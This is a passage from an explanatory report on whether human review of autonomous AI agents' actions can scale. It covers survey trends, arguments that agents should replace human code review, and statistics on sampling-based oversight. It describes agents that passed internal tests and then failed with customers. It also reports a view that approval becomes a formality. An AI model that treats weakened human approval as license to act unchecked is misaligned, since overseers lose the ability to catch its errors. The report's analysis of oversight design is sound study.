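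Newer figures suggest that companies may be growing more cautious. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on two surveys by the news site VentureBeat. Among organisations that use autonomous agents, the share that let some changes go live after automated evaluation alone, or planned to within a year, fell from 75% in July 2026 to 56% in August. The share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

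The fall from 75% to 56% is weak evidence of a general change of mind, because the two surveys had different, self-selected respondents. More of the 140 August respondents made the final decision on buying AI products, although the share also fell among those buyers alone, from 88% to 61%. The groups may have differed in other ways too, since reported use of OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% in the same month, a jump that is hard to explain by real adoption.

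Of the August respondents whose organisations test agents before release, 61% reported that at least one agent or feature had passed internal tests and then failed with customers in the previous 12 months. This is a plausible reason for caution, but the survey doesn't show how many releases went well or whether human approval would have stopped the failures.

### Can review keep up with thousands of agents?

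TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) objects to human review on the grounds that companies will soon run agents by the thousands. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues similarly that developers with agents produce more code than people can read, that human reviewers are poor at finding deep logical errors, and that approval becomes a formality. It concludes that coding agents should take over the inspection.

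The measurements above support part of this argument, since people missed most of the silent defects, but the measurements do not show that models would have caught those defects. Models can miss faults that depend on a field's conventions, and an agent can't know what a user wants if nobody has written it down. Some teams divide the work between models and people. According to *Who Approved This?*, Anthropic's review agents comment on nearly every internal pull request but do not approve any.

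The objection to human review is strongest when people must approve each action. If 1,000 booking agents each take 20 actions a day and every approval takes 30 seconds, people would spend about 167 hours a day on approvals. An hour spent improving a design that all the agents share affects all 20,000 daily actions. Reviewing designs saves less time if every customer gets a different one or if agents keep rewriting their own.

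Pan and colleagues suggest that human participation may remain a deliberate design principle even as models improve. Their survey shows what teams did in 2025, so it can't be used to establish what they will do later. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues give a more specific reason to expect human participation to last. Their participants changed their minds about what counted as correct while they watched the agent work, much like the graders whose criteria drifted. One was satisfied with five of the six recipes the agent should have found. Better models won't remove the need to ask users what counts as correct, although they may reduce how often teams have to ask.

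Sampling also saves reviewers time, because the sample doesn't have to grow with the number of agents. If a reviewer checks 60 randomly chosen runs and finds no fault, the developers can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of runs are faulty, whether there were a thousand runs or a million. This assumes the reviewer never overlooks a fault. If the reviewer catches only 39% of faults, the success rate in the silent-defect experiment, the limit rises to about 12%. A sample of 60 would almost certainly miss a double charge that happens once in 10,000 bookings, so rare and expensive errors need an automatic check on every run.
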